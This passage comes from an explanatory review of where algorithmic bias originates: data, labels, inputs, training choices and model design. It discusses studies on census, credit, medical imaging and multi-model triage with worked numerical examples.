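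For error rates, statistical bias, variance and noise do not simply add up. Suppose 80% of patients with certain features relapse, so the best prediction is "yes", but 60% of the possible training samples produce a model that predicts "no". The average error rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 80%, or 56%. Extra data that made every model predict "no" would raise it to 80%. Variance lowers the error rate here, and in such cases it gets a minus sign in Chen and colleagues' formula for error rates. They also suggest comparing the statistical bias of two models without estimating noise, reasoning that noise is the same for both and cancels. That is safe for squared error but not for error rates, because the formula for error rates multiplies noise by a factor that depends on the model.

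### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their approach on three datasets. In one, they used 32,561 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, leaving sex out of the inputs. A random forest missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. Among people who earned $50,000 or less, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the men and 3.3% of the women.

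Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Curves of the form αn^(−β) + δ were then fitted to the error rates, where n is the sample size and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curves implied remaining gaps of about 0.04 in the false negative rate and 0.08 in the false positive rate. The false positive gap was already 0.078, so more records of the same kind would not reduce it.

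Noise may explain part of what remains. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, though another gave ranges that almost entirely overlapped. We would expect some difference from the base rates alone, because predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for about 30% of men but only 10% of women. Chen and colleagues also looked for groups where new variables might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a far wider gap than in other occupations. They suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

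Chen and colleagues predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Errors were most common for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" and least common for Hispanic patients. White patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the lowest error rate, so group size cannot be the whole explanation. Base rates cannot be either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates. Extra records narrowed some of the gaps. But among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups and extra records seemed unlikely to help, so the researchers recommend adding laboratory results and fuller histories.

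The third task was to predict star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of them about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's, and the 95% interval for the gap was about 0.09 to 0.18. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same point for both, 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested that noise did not cause the gap and that more reviews of women's books could eliminate it. In a further test with 1,939 reviews of men's books, adding reviews of women's books eventually reduced the error for women's books to far below that for men's, so targeted sampling can overshoot.

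The evidence on sample size is the strongest in these studies, because Chen and colleagues changed the sample size and measured the gap again. The estimates for unlimited data are much weaker. On a five-star scale, a squared error of 0.0011 means a typical error of about 0.03 stars, and ratings from people who write similar reviews surely differ by more than that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise and statistical bias are hard to separate when there are many features, and that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge on the true value without assumptions about the data.

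*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) offers a simpler test that doesn't require estimating the best possible prediction. The test sorts people by a characteristic such as age, subtracts the overall average error from each person's error, and keeps a running total of the results. If the model starts to overestimate at a certain age, the total changes direction there. A second running total, of squared errors, shows where the errors become more spread out. In simulations with 500 records, the better of two versions of the test correctly identified 89% of the gaps due only to a shift in the average error and 83% of those due only to a change in spread.

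Debelak calls the spread "variance", but it also includes what Chen and colleagues call noise. A wide spread can therefore mean that the group has too few records, or that its outcomes are hard to predict from these features, in which case more records with the same features won't help. The test can also pick the wrong characteristic. In one simulation, essays on a certain topic received unfairly low scores, and girls and boys tended to choose different topics. The test found a problem in every run but identified the topic as the source in only 66% of them.

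### Keeping the data and changing the model

The most direct way to look for the algorithm's own contribution is to keep the data and try other models. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did this for American credit scores. A widely used commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, was worse at ranking mortgage applicants by their risk of default if they belonged to a minority or had a low income. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for those in the poorest quarter. (Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers used defaults on other debts, such as car loans.)

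They then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or re-weighted the records so that both groups counted equally. Among the models they tried, the choice of model therefore contributed almost nothing to the gap.

The contents of the credit files mattered far more. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine classes by the length of their files, whether they had a mortgage and whether they had defaulted before. Differences in the mix of classes explained 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson call this a back-of-the-envelope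 calculation, since a group's AUC is not simply an average of the AUCs within its classes.

Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default. Unreported defaults could explain this, since some lenders don't report them, but adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap. These borrowers may instead have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson call all of this data bias. But if the records describe an unstable income correctly, it would not be data bias in the sense of a mismatch. In Chen and colleagues' terms, it would be noise.

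*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) similarly distinguishes unfairness inherent in the data distribution from unfairness that remains because a developer has not found the best fair model. In tests where the distribution was known, leading methods for making models fairer came close to the limit imposed by the data, so better algorithms could have improved fairness only slightly.

### From true productivity to a score

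In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) examine a different gap, the difference between two groups' average scores when a firm ranks job applicants. They call the learning algorithm the *trainer* and the model it produces the *screener*. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training procedure, including its data, training produces the screener mechanically. They conclude that the screener cannot add bias of its own, and that investigators should examine the choices behind the trainer. If an outside expert reran the training with the same materials and got a much more accurate screener, that would suggest that the original was poorly built or tampered with.

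Let x be a complete description of an applicant and f(x) the applicant's true productivity. For any function v, let D(v) be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. D(f) is then the gap in true productivity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *structural disadvantage*. A developer moves away from f in three steps:

- *Outcome*: the developer measures performance by g(x), such as a manager's rating, instead of f(x).
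- *Inputs*: the developer has only a reduced description r(x), such as an application form, and needs a function h that predicts performance from it.
- *Training*: the developer doesn't know h and uses an estimate, t, from past records.

The gap in the final scores is D(t∘r), where t∘r means applying t to r(x). Adding and subtracting the gaps in between gives

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

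If the four gaps are 5, 10, 9 and 11 points, this becomes 11 = 5 + 5 − 1 + 2. The choice of outcome adds 5 points to the original 5, the choice of inputs removes 1, and training adds 2.

A hiring example shows how a step can reduce a gap. Suppose men lead by 8 points in winning new customers and women lead by 3 in keeping existing ones, so men's true lead is 5. Managers also unfairly penalise career breaks in their ratings, which lowers women's ratings by 5 points more than men's and widens the gap to 10. The application form contains nothing about keeping customers, so predictions from it leave out women's 3-point lead. It also contains so little about career breaks that the predictions reproduce only 1 point of the 5-point penalty. The inputs therefore add 3 points to the gap and remove 4, which reduces it to 9. This net change of −1 doesn't prove that the form is good, because the form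 still leaves out a real strength of the women.

Kleinberg and colleagues give more realistic examples of each step. A data-entry firm might measure output by hours at work, which could count against women with more duties at home. An employer that knows which school applicants attended but not their grades cannot recognise those who did well at a poor school. And if a manager hires women only when they interview badly, a trainer will learn from the records to underestimate women with good applications. This last fault is selection bias, but it occurs in the training step, so the training term includes more than the algorithm's own contribution.

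The size of each term also depends on the scale of the scores. If the company doubled every final score, its ranking and hires would stay the same, but the final gap would be 22 and training would appear to add 13 points instead of 2. The sum is informative only if all four functions use the same units, such as expected sales.

### A gap from data without one

Training can produce a gap even if the outcomes in the data are equal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' shares of favourable outcomes, which is not a performance gap. Their smallest example has two women and two men:

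| | Performance | Actual income | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | High | High | High |
| Woman 2 | Low | Low | Low |
| Man 1 | Low | High | Low |
| Man 2 | Low | Low | Low |

Half of each sex has a high income, so the data show no discrimination by this measure. A model that uses only performance predicts a high income for one of the two women and neither of the men, a gap of 1/2. Kleinberg and colleagues' sum divides this gap by source. One of the three low performers has a high income, so the best probabilities are 1 for the high performer and 1/3 for each low performer. These average 2/3 for women and 1/3 for men, so limiting the inputs to performance creates a gap of 1/3. Turning the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions widens it to 1/2.

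Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with real data. They used an existing method to alter the outcomes in census records so that the difference between the sexes was only 0.007. Five kinds of model trained on these records produced differences of 0.092 to 0.248. On German credit records, the models reduced the difference from 0.141 in the data to at most 0.054 in the predictions. On two other datasets, they changed the difference little.

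They go too far in concluding that discrimination in a model is independent of discrimination in its training data unless the model is perfect. The share of a group that receives favourable predictions can differ from the share that has favourable outcomes by no more than the model's error rate for that group, so an accurate model's predictions must stay close to the data. Equal overall rates in the data can also hide differences between subgroups. In another of their examples, 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes overall, but women are 22 percentage points ahead in one employment sector and 24 points behind in the other.

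### What each sum can detect

| | Chen and colleagues | Kleinberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Difference in prediction error | Difference in average score |
| Terms | Noise, statistical bias, variance | Structural disadvantage, outcome, inputs, training |
| Assumption | The recorded labels are correct | A true outcome exists, though nobody observes it |

Chen and colleagues exclude biased labels from their analysis, so their sum would be zero for the uninsured patients in the previous section, whose relapses the hospital recorded only half the time. Kleinberg and colleagues include a term for this problem, the choice of outcome, but calculating it requires f, which they acknowledge the designer does not have. In the hiring example, the company could find the 10-point gap in ratings from its own files, but not how much of it came from structural disadvantage and how much from unfair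 rating.

Average scores also hide errors that cancel out. If a screener gave every woman the women's average score, none of Kleinberg and colleagues' terms would change, even though the company could no longer tell a good saleswoman from a bad one. Chen and colleagues' sum would include this as a large error for women.

### Does the order of the steps matter?

Kleinberg and colleagues change the outcome first and the inputs second. If the company in the hiring example had instead started by using the application form to predict true productivity, women would have lost credit for keeping customers, and the gap would have risen from 5 to 8. Switching to managers' ratings would then have added 1 point, the part of the ratings' penalty that shows up in predictions based on the form.

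| | Choice of outcome | Choice of inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome first | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Inputs first | +1 | +3 | +4 |

The shares depend on the order, and the inputs' share even changes sign. Kleinberg and colleagues' order is a sensible convention, but it isn't mathematically necessary. The terms in Chen and colleagues' sum for squared error don't depend on an order, because each is defined separately once the features, the procedure and the sample size are fixed. Adding a feature can still change all three terms.

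Economists have faced a similar difficulty since 1973 with the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which divides a difference in averages, such as a wage gap, into a part due to people's characteristics and a part due to how much those characteristics count. Blattner and Nelson's calculation is related. Suppose a lender's model is wrong for 10% of people with long credit files in both groups. Among people with short files, it is wrong for 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Short files make up 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so the overall error rates are 12% and 25%. Giving group A the same mix of files as group B would raise its error rate by 3 points, while giving group B the same mix as group A would lower its rate by 9. The mix of files therefore explains either 3 or 9 of the 13 points, depending on which group's mix is changed.

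*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) notes that common compromises include averaging the two groups' figures and fitting one regression to everyone together. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) reports that this choice can reverse the conclusion.

Several newer methods use the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. With training kept last, the hiring example would give 3 points to the outcome and 1 to the inputs. This treats the factors evenly, but the average is still a convention. The company can't use it to predict what would happen if it replaced the ratings. That would lower the gap by 1 point if the company kept the form and by 5 if it had complete information.

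*Model-Agnostic Decomposition* applies game-theoretic attribution to differences in averages and does not require a linear model. For linear models, *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) separates direct from indirect bias. For example, a score might add 2 points for being male and half a point for each year of experience. If men average six more years of experience than women, the 5-point gap consists of 2 points directly from sex and 3 indirectly through experience. Deleting sex from the inputs and retraining might not shrink the gap by 2 points, because the weight on experience could change to compensate.

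*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides a performance gap between two populations into differences in people's basic characteristics, in their other features given those characteristics, and in outcomes given all the features. It then uses Shapley values to give each variable a share. A large share in the outcome part may mean that the outcome itself behaves differently in the two populations, that its measurement or definition differs, or that the data omit a useful variable. To tell these apart, an investigator has to check the measurements, collect the missing variable, or change one part of the process, as in a randomised test, and see whether the gap changes.

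## Experiments that change the data, the programmers or the algorithm

In June 2020 a picture of Barack Obama started an argument among AI researchers about which part of a system makes its output biased. PULSE, a program from Duke University, takes a low-resolution photograph of a face and generates a sharp one that matches the original when reduced to the same resolution. It turned a blurry photograph of Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI chief, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the program had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African.

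Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing" and that harms could not be reduced to dataset bias (Synced, 2020). LeCun answered that he had never meant data were the only cause. According to an account in The Gradient, he then listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the measure of error that training minimises) and how people deploy the system. He still considered data the main one, because modern neural networks learn their own features from raw images, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training. Alex Rubinsteyn objected that this was "also an algorithmic choice".

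LeCun's remark about Senegal describes an experiment that changes the data but not the system. Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, suggested keeping the data the same and changing the algorithm. He predicted that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but that more people might look Black if it minimised absolute error. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when PULSE's developers trained the program on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, so the more diverse data did not make the results uniform.

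Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, argues against LeCun's emphasis at greater length in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), which disputes the belief that a model reflects bias in its data but adds none. She argues that developers can fix data only if they know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete, reliable records of them. *Bias in the Machine?* describes these conditions as rarely met. A hospital that never recorded disability, for instance, cannot balance its data by disability, but it can change how long it trains a model or whether it uses privacy protection, both of which can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. Hooker adds that such changes may be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection.

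LeCun's longer list of causes is compatible with every cause on Hooker's. The remaining dispute was over how much each cause contributes, which requires experiments to determine.

### Biased programmers or biased data?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested two popular explanations in one randomised experiment. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of facts found on a job application. Most did this as a graded assignment for a university course, and 60 were freelancers hired online. Each engineer then made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The true scores came from a standardised test in an OECD survey of adult skills, so they did not depend on a manager's opinion.

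The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group received representative training data.
- The control group received data with realistic selection bias. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in the registered plan for the experiment, describe this as bias against women, in a "dataset of convenience" whose members fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.
- Another group received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
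- The last group received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for selection bias.

The researchers also varied the incentives. Under the registered plan, students faced a higher or lower accuracy threshold for passing and could earn more or less extra credit. To check for direct discrimination, the researchers included people in the test data whose characteristics were identical except for sex.

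Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But a third of the benefit of better data came from extra effort by the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data were good.

There was no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or those with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased programs. The test measures unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, is hard to reconcile with that result. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an MIT summary of a talk by Cowgill, says that biased data and biased programmers both affected the outcome because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. This is evidence that effort matters, but it doesn't show that prejudice does.

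The engineers' sex did matter in another way. Programs written by two men were more likely to make the same errors than programs written by a man and a woman, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results. This is an argument for mixed teams even if no member is less prejudiced than the others.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

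Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the flaw in the data caused bias. It is less certain that the flaw caused most of the bias, because the researchers decided how flawed the data would be. With a milder selection problem, the data would have accounted for a smaller share. The researchers also could not assign engineers' sex or attitudes at random, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the null result provides little evidence about those engineers.

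The task also left few decisions that prejudice could influence, because the researchers had already chosen the outcome, supplied the features and defined the population. At the invented hospital, the committee made those decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues would tell an investigator to examine them. *Biased Programmers?* shows that engineers' demographics and implicit attitudes made no detectable difference on one well-specified task with a sound label.

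### Changing who is in the training data

Cowgill and colleagues let engineers choose their own methods. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), by contrast, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues kept the method the same and changed only the sex of the patients. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differing base rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, and confirmed the pattern with two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays.

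Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the images came from the under-represented sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. A network trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on women as one trained only on women, with half as many images of them. Past a certain point, replacing images of men with images of women barely improved performance on women and reduced it on men.

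This shows that an unbalanced training set can create a performance gap by itself, but it doesn't show that imbalance explains the gaps in existing systems. Women supply 43.5% of the images in the main collection, which is closer to balance than the 25% that produced the gap in the experiment. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a similar network on three public collections, including that one, and found that it performed better on men in all three. The gap was smaller in the two collections with more balanced numbers, which fits the experiment. But the collections may differ in other ways, and a gap that persists in nearly balanced data probably has some other cause as well.

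Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that balance matters a great deal for some groups and not at all for others. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and trained them further on sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The tasks involved chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits. A model that detects fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether the further training used only them or left them out. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training left that source out.

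Three common assumptions did not reliably predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. The assumptions were that a group would benefit if it was scarce in the earlier training data, if the model performed badly on it, or if one outcome was much more common than the other within it. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the original X-ray training data, yet more images of them brought no improvement.

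Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer lies in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an image before a final layer classifies it. If men and women with the same disease produce similar numbers, lessons from one sex carry over to the other. To measure similarity, they use the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event S:

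TV = max over S of |P₁(S) − P₀(S)|

Suppose this distance is 0.02 between ill men and ill women, and also between healthy men and healthy women. Let S be the set of representations that the final layer flags. By definition, the shares of ill men and ill women it flags can differ by at most 2 percentage points, and the same is true for healthy men and women. Retraining the final layer on a different mix of men and women therefore cannot create a large gap in error rates. This guarantee holds only if the rest of the network stays fixed. Otherwise, the evidence is a correlation between the distance and the effect of balancing the data, and some preliminary experiments suggest that the link is causal.

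These results conflict less with Larrazabal and colleagues' than they seem to, because the models had different earlier training. Alloula and colleagues' models had already been trained on a random sample of the dataset, so even at a share of 0% they had been trained on some examples of the group. Larrazabal and colleagues started with networks that had been trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays. A hospital building a model from scratch therefore has more reason to worry about balance than one adapting a model already trained on data from people like its patients.

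### Predicting whether more data will help

Chen and colleagues had to add records and retrain before they could see whether a gap would narrow. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, try to predict this from a small sample. Their measure, AEquity, estimates how many records an algorithm needs to learn a group's data. They train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and reconstructs records, on samples of increasing size and measure how quickly its errors fall. If Black and white patients' records are harder to learn together than separately, they recommend collecting more records from the disadvantaged group; otherwise, they expect balanced data to be enough.

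They tested this on nine findings in chest X-rays and reported that it reduced the difference in AUC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%. Three of the findings show how much that range conceals:

| Finding | White AUC, before | Black AUC, before | White AUC, after | Black AUC, after | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 90.6% |
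| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 29.0% |

For atelectasis, the model improved greatly for Black patients and slightly for white patients. For edema, it improved for both groups, and the gap reversed. For consolidation, it got worse for both groups. The 96.5% reduction was for an enlarged heart, where the two groups' AUCs were initially 0.76 and 0.75.

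These results came from the network ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, a newer and generally more accurate type of network, the largest gaps hardly changed. The gap fell from 7.4 points to 7.0 for a collapsed lung and from 5.3 to about 5 for consolidation. It stayed at 3.6 for an enlarged mediastinum, the central part of the chest, because the method's recommended mix of patients was the usual one.

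AEquity can also compare labels. In the health-cost data that Paulus and Kent discuss, Gulamali and colleagues compared Black and white patients whom a model placed in the high-risk category. With total cost as the label, the two groups' AEquity values differed by 0.47, which means that one group needed about 39% more records, since the scale is logarithmic. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the values did not differ significantly. This comparison is a useful check for label bias, but someone must first have recorded a better label.

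Using data from a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues reduced a racial gap in predicting deaths by up to 80%. They collected proportionally more data on Black participants and switched from predicting death within one year to death within five. A smaller gap at five years does not help a doctor who needs to know a patient's risk for the next year. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot show why a group's data are harder to learn, which matters because poorer images, more varied illness and careless labelling would need different remedies.

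### Keeping the data and changing the algorithm

A small example shows how the algorithm itself can contribute to bias. Suppose a hospital has records of 90 patients in group A, who each stayed 10 days, and 10 patients in group B, who each stayed 20 days. Its model is so simple that it must predict the same length of stay for everyone.

A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 11 days, while one trained to minimise absolute error predicts the median, 10 days. The median is exactly right for group A but even worse than the average for group B. El Mhamdi expected absolute error to help the minority in PULSE. He may have been right about that system, but here it hurts the minority. The choice of error measure matters, but someone has to test it to learn which group it favours.

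*Differentially private* training limits how much anyone can learn from a finished model about a single person's record. The usual method caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. With squared error, each record pulls the prediction towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the prediction. When the prediction is 11 days, the 90 records in group A each pull it down with a force of 1 and the 10 in group B each pull it up with a force of 9, so the forces balance. If the hospital caps each pull at 1, group B's total force drops from 90 to 10, and the prediction settles at about 10.1 days.

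| Training method | Prediction (days) | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Absolute error | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared error with capped influence | 10.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The noise also affects small groups more. If the model made a separate prediction for each group, noise that shifted an average over 90 patients by 0.1 days would shift an average over 10 patients by 0.9 days. Capping can narrow a gap in other cases, such as when erroneous extreme records from the larger group distort predictions for the smaller one.

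*Compression*, which Suresh and Guttag give as an example of learning bias, shrinks a model, often by deleting weights. Suppose one weight lowers the error rate from 30% to 10% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, and another lowers it from 12% to 10% for everyone. Deleting the first weight lowers overall accuracy by 1 point, and deleting the second lowers it by 2. Software that deletes the weight with the least effect on overall accuracy will therefore remove the first and triple the small group's error rate. If the weight with the least effect helped only the larger group, deleting it would narrow the gap between the groups.

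Training time can also affect groups unequally. When a model starts with equally bad predictions for two groups and has a separate weight for each, each round of training corrects the larger group's weight faster, because that group contributes more to the average error. Suppose each round removes 45% of the remaining error for a group with 90% of the records and 5% for a group with the other 10%. After five rounds, 5% of the larger group's original error remains, compared with 77% of the smaller group's. After 50 rounds, the smaller group is down to 8%. A developer who stops when overall accuracy looks good may therefore stop too early for the smaller group, but training for too long can make a model memorise that group's few records instead of learning general patterns from them.

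Developers also choose between models with the same overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of patients belong to group A and the rest to group B. One model is wrong for 12% of each group, and another is wrong for 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Both are wrong for 12% of patients overall, so a developer who compares only overall accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Choosing the first model avoids a 10-point gap between the groups without lowering overall accuracy. But if the developer tries fifty models and picks the one with the smallest gap, some of its advantage will be luck, so the developer needs to check the gap on new patients.

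These calculations show that each choice can create or close a gap, but not how often it does so in practice. In one of Gulamali and colleagues' results, the gap for atelectasis before they changed the mix of patients was about 5 points with ResNet-50 and half a point with the vision transformer. The transformer was also far more accurate for both races, and the two networks may have had different earlier training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Still, replacing the network reduced that gap about as much as AEquity's targeted data collection did. In Blattner and Nelson's credit data, by contrast, changing the model hardly affected the gap.

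### Teams of language models

In some newer medical systems, several language models discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that discussion will average out their individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also averages out bias. For each of 120 real emergency cases, they wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. In each team, five copies of one model rated the case independently, discussed it for two rounds and passed their answers to a final step that produced the team's decision. The researchers tested 20 kinds of team, combining five model families with four communication patterns.

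The main outcome was urgency on a five-level scale. Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from white to Black altered the urgency rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model rated the Black patient as more urgent. Llama, for instance, rated the Black patient as more urgent in 99 cases and less urgent in 11. All 20 kinds of team also rated Black patients as more urgent in their final decisions, by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. Of 60 separate runs, 57 had a difference in that direction and three had none.

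Discussion did not remove the difference, as basic statistics would predict. Suppose each model's error is c + e, where c is the same for all five models and the e's are independent, with variance σ². Averaging the five answers reduces the variance to σ²/5 but does not change c. The team members were copies of one model, so they shared much of their bias.

Wang and colleagues also claim that every model has some pattern of communication that amplifies its bias, and that the pattern differs between models. The evidence for this is much weaker. These are the results for teams of Mistral models, showing how much more urgent the ratings were for Black patients:

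| Who reads whose answers | Before discussion | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone's | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Each reads two neighbours' | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Each reads the previous one's | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| A central model reads all the others' | 0.056 | 0.025 |

The pattern of communication cannot affect the models' answers before they communicate. The differences in the first column of figures must therefore be chance, and they are larger than those in the second. Across all 20 kinds of team, the difference grew in 12, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. The study gives good evidence that discussion does not reliably remove a shared bias, but not that particular ways of organising the discussion make the bias better or worse.

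Whether this is algorithmic bias in the performance sense depends on the measure. The average size of the errors differed by at most 0.034 of a level between Black and white patients. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so rating Black patients as more urgent brought some of those ratings slightly closer to the truth. A measure that counts overestimates and underestimates as opposite in sign would show the difference in ratings, because both versions of a case have the same true urgency and any difference in their average ratings is a difference in average error.

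Wang and colleagues found that adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the difference by no more than about 0.02. Race had already influenced the ratings that the five models passed to that step. Prompting every model to recognise and correct its own bias made the bias worse in 17 of the 20 kinds of team.

Their preferred solution gives each of the five models different information about the patient's race and bases the final decision on a text that leaves race out. By the last round of discussion, the difference between the model told "Black" and the model told "white" was 67% to 94% smaller than in ordinary teams, provided that every model could read the others' answers. But models that read one another's answers tend to agree, so the smaller difference may reflect conformity more than fairness. The final decision cannot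 vary with the patient's stated race because the team makes only one decision per patient.

Leaving race out of the case from the start gives the same guarantee, and accuracy differs from the ordinary teams' by at most 0.04 of a level. Wang and colleagues argue that their approach could still help when other details reveal a patient's race, but in their experiment race was a single word that was easy to delete.

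### Why a successful repair does not locate the bias

Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in which medical researchers tried to repair biased models. The studies were published up to November 2022, before large language models became common in medicine. In 30 of them (86%), the researchers reported that their repair had reduced bias. In three they reported that it was ineffective, and in two that they observed no effect.

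Each team judged success by its own standards, so the 86% measures how often published researchers were satisfied with their results. None of the teams consulted patients or other affected people about how large a reduction in bias would matter. All 35 studies used past records and none tested a repair in real care, so the figure doesn't show how often patients benefited. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect publication bias, meaning that successful repairs were more likely to be published.

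Four of the five studies that added a protected characteristic such as race to the model reported success, as did three of the four that removed one. Either change can be right, depending on the system, as earlier examples of models with and without group membership showed. These results give no general reason to blame bias on including race or on leaving it out.

Every repair to the data before training, and every repair to the training procedure, also counted as effective. A repair at one stage can work even if the bias began at another. Suppose the readmission model gives some women a 20% risk, but 30% of them return. Adding 0.54 to s in the logistic formula raises their predicted risk to 30%. This repair acts on the model's output, but it works whether the bias came from training data that missed some of the women's readmissions, a formula that lacked a necessary term for sex, or a weight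 that a programmer entered wrongly.

A successful repair does not necessarily show where the fault lies. In *Disparity Laundering*, deleting race from the case description removed the difference between Black and white patients, although the fault lay in how the models responded to the description, not in the description itself. A failed repair is no more reliable for locating the fault. Deleting race at the final step achieved almost nothing, even though the mention of race had set off the chain. Cowgill and colleagues' technical advice mostly failed because engineers did not follow it, so the failure is little evidence of whether the advice was sound.

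Sometimes a gap has no single cause. In the length-of-stay example, group B's large error requires both a shortage of its records and a model that must predict the same number for everyone. Using equal numbers of records from each group moves the prediction to 15 days and closes the 8-day gap. Letting the model make a separate prediction for each group also closes the gap, even with the original records. A researcher who tried only one of these changes could attribute the whole gap to whatever they changed, whether the data or the algorithm.

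During the argument over PULSE, the statistician Kareem Carr made much the same point, writing that people could adjust the algorithm, the data or both. For the hospital, making separate predictions is the better repair because the predictions are then right for everyone. With equal numbers of records, the prediction is wrong by 5 days for everyone, which is worse for group A than before. Both repairs reduce the gap between the groups' errors to zero, so the hospital has to compare the errors themselves to choose between them.

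## Audits of systems in use

Someone who audits a commercial system from outside can feed it photographs or recordings, or obtain its past scores, and compare the results for different groups. Unlike the researchers in the previous section, the auditor usually can't retrain the model to see whether a performance gap changes. Some of the best-known evidence of these gaps comes from such audits, but the audits differ greatly in how much they reveal about the cause.

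### Classifying faces

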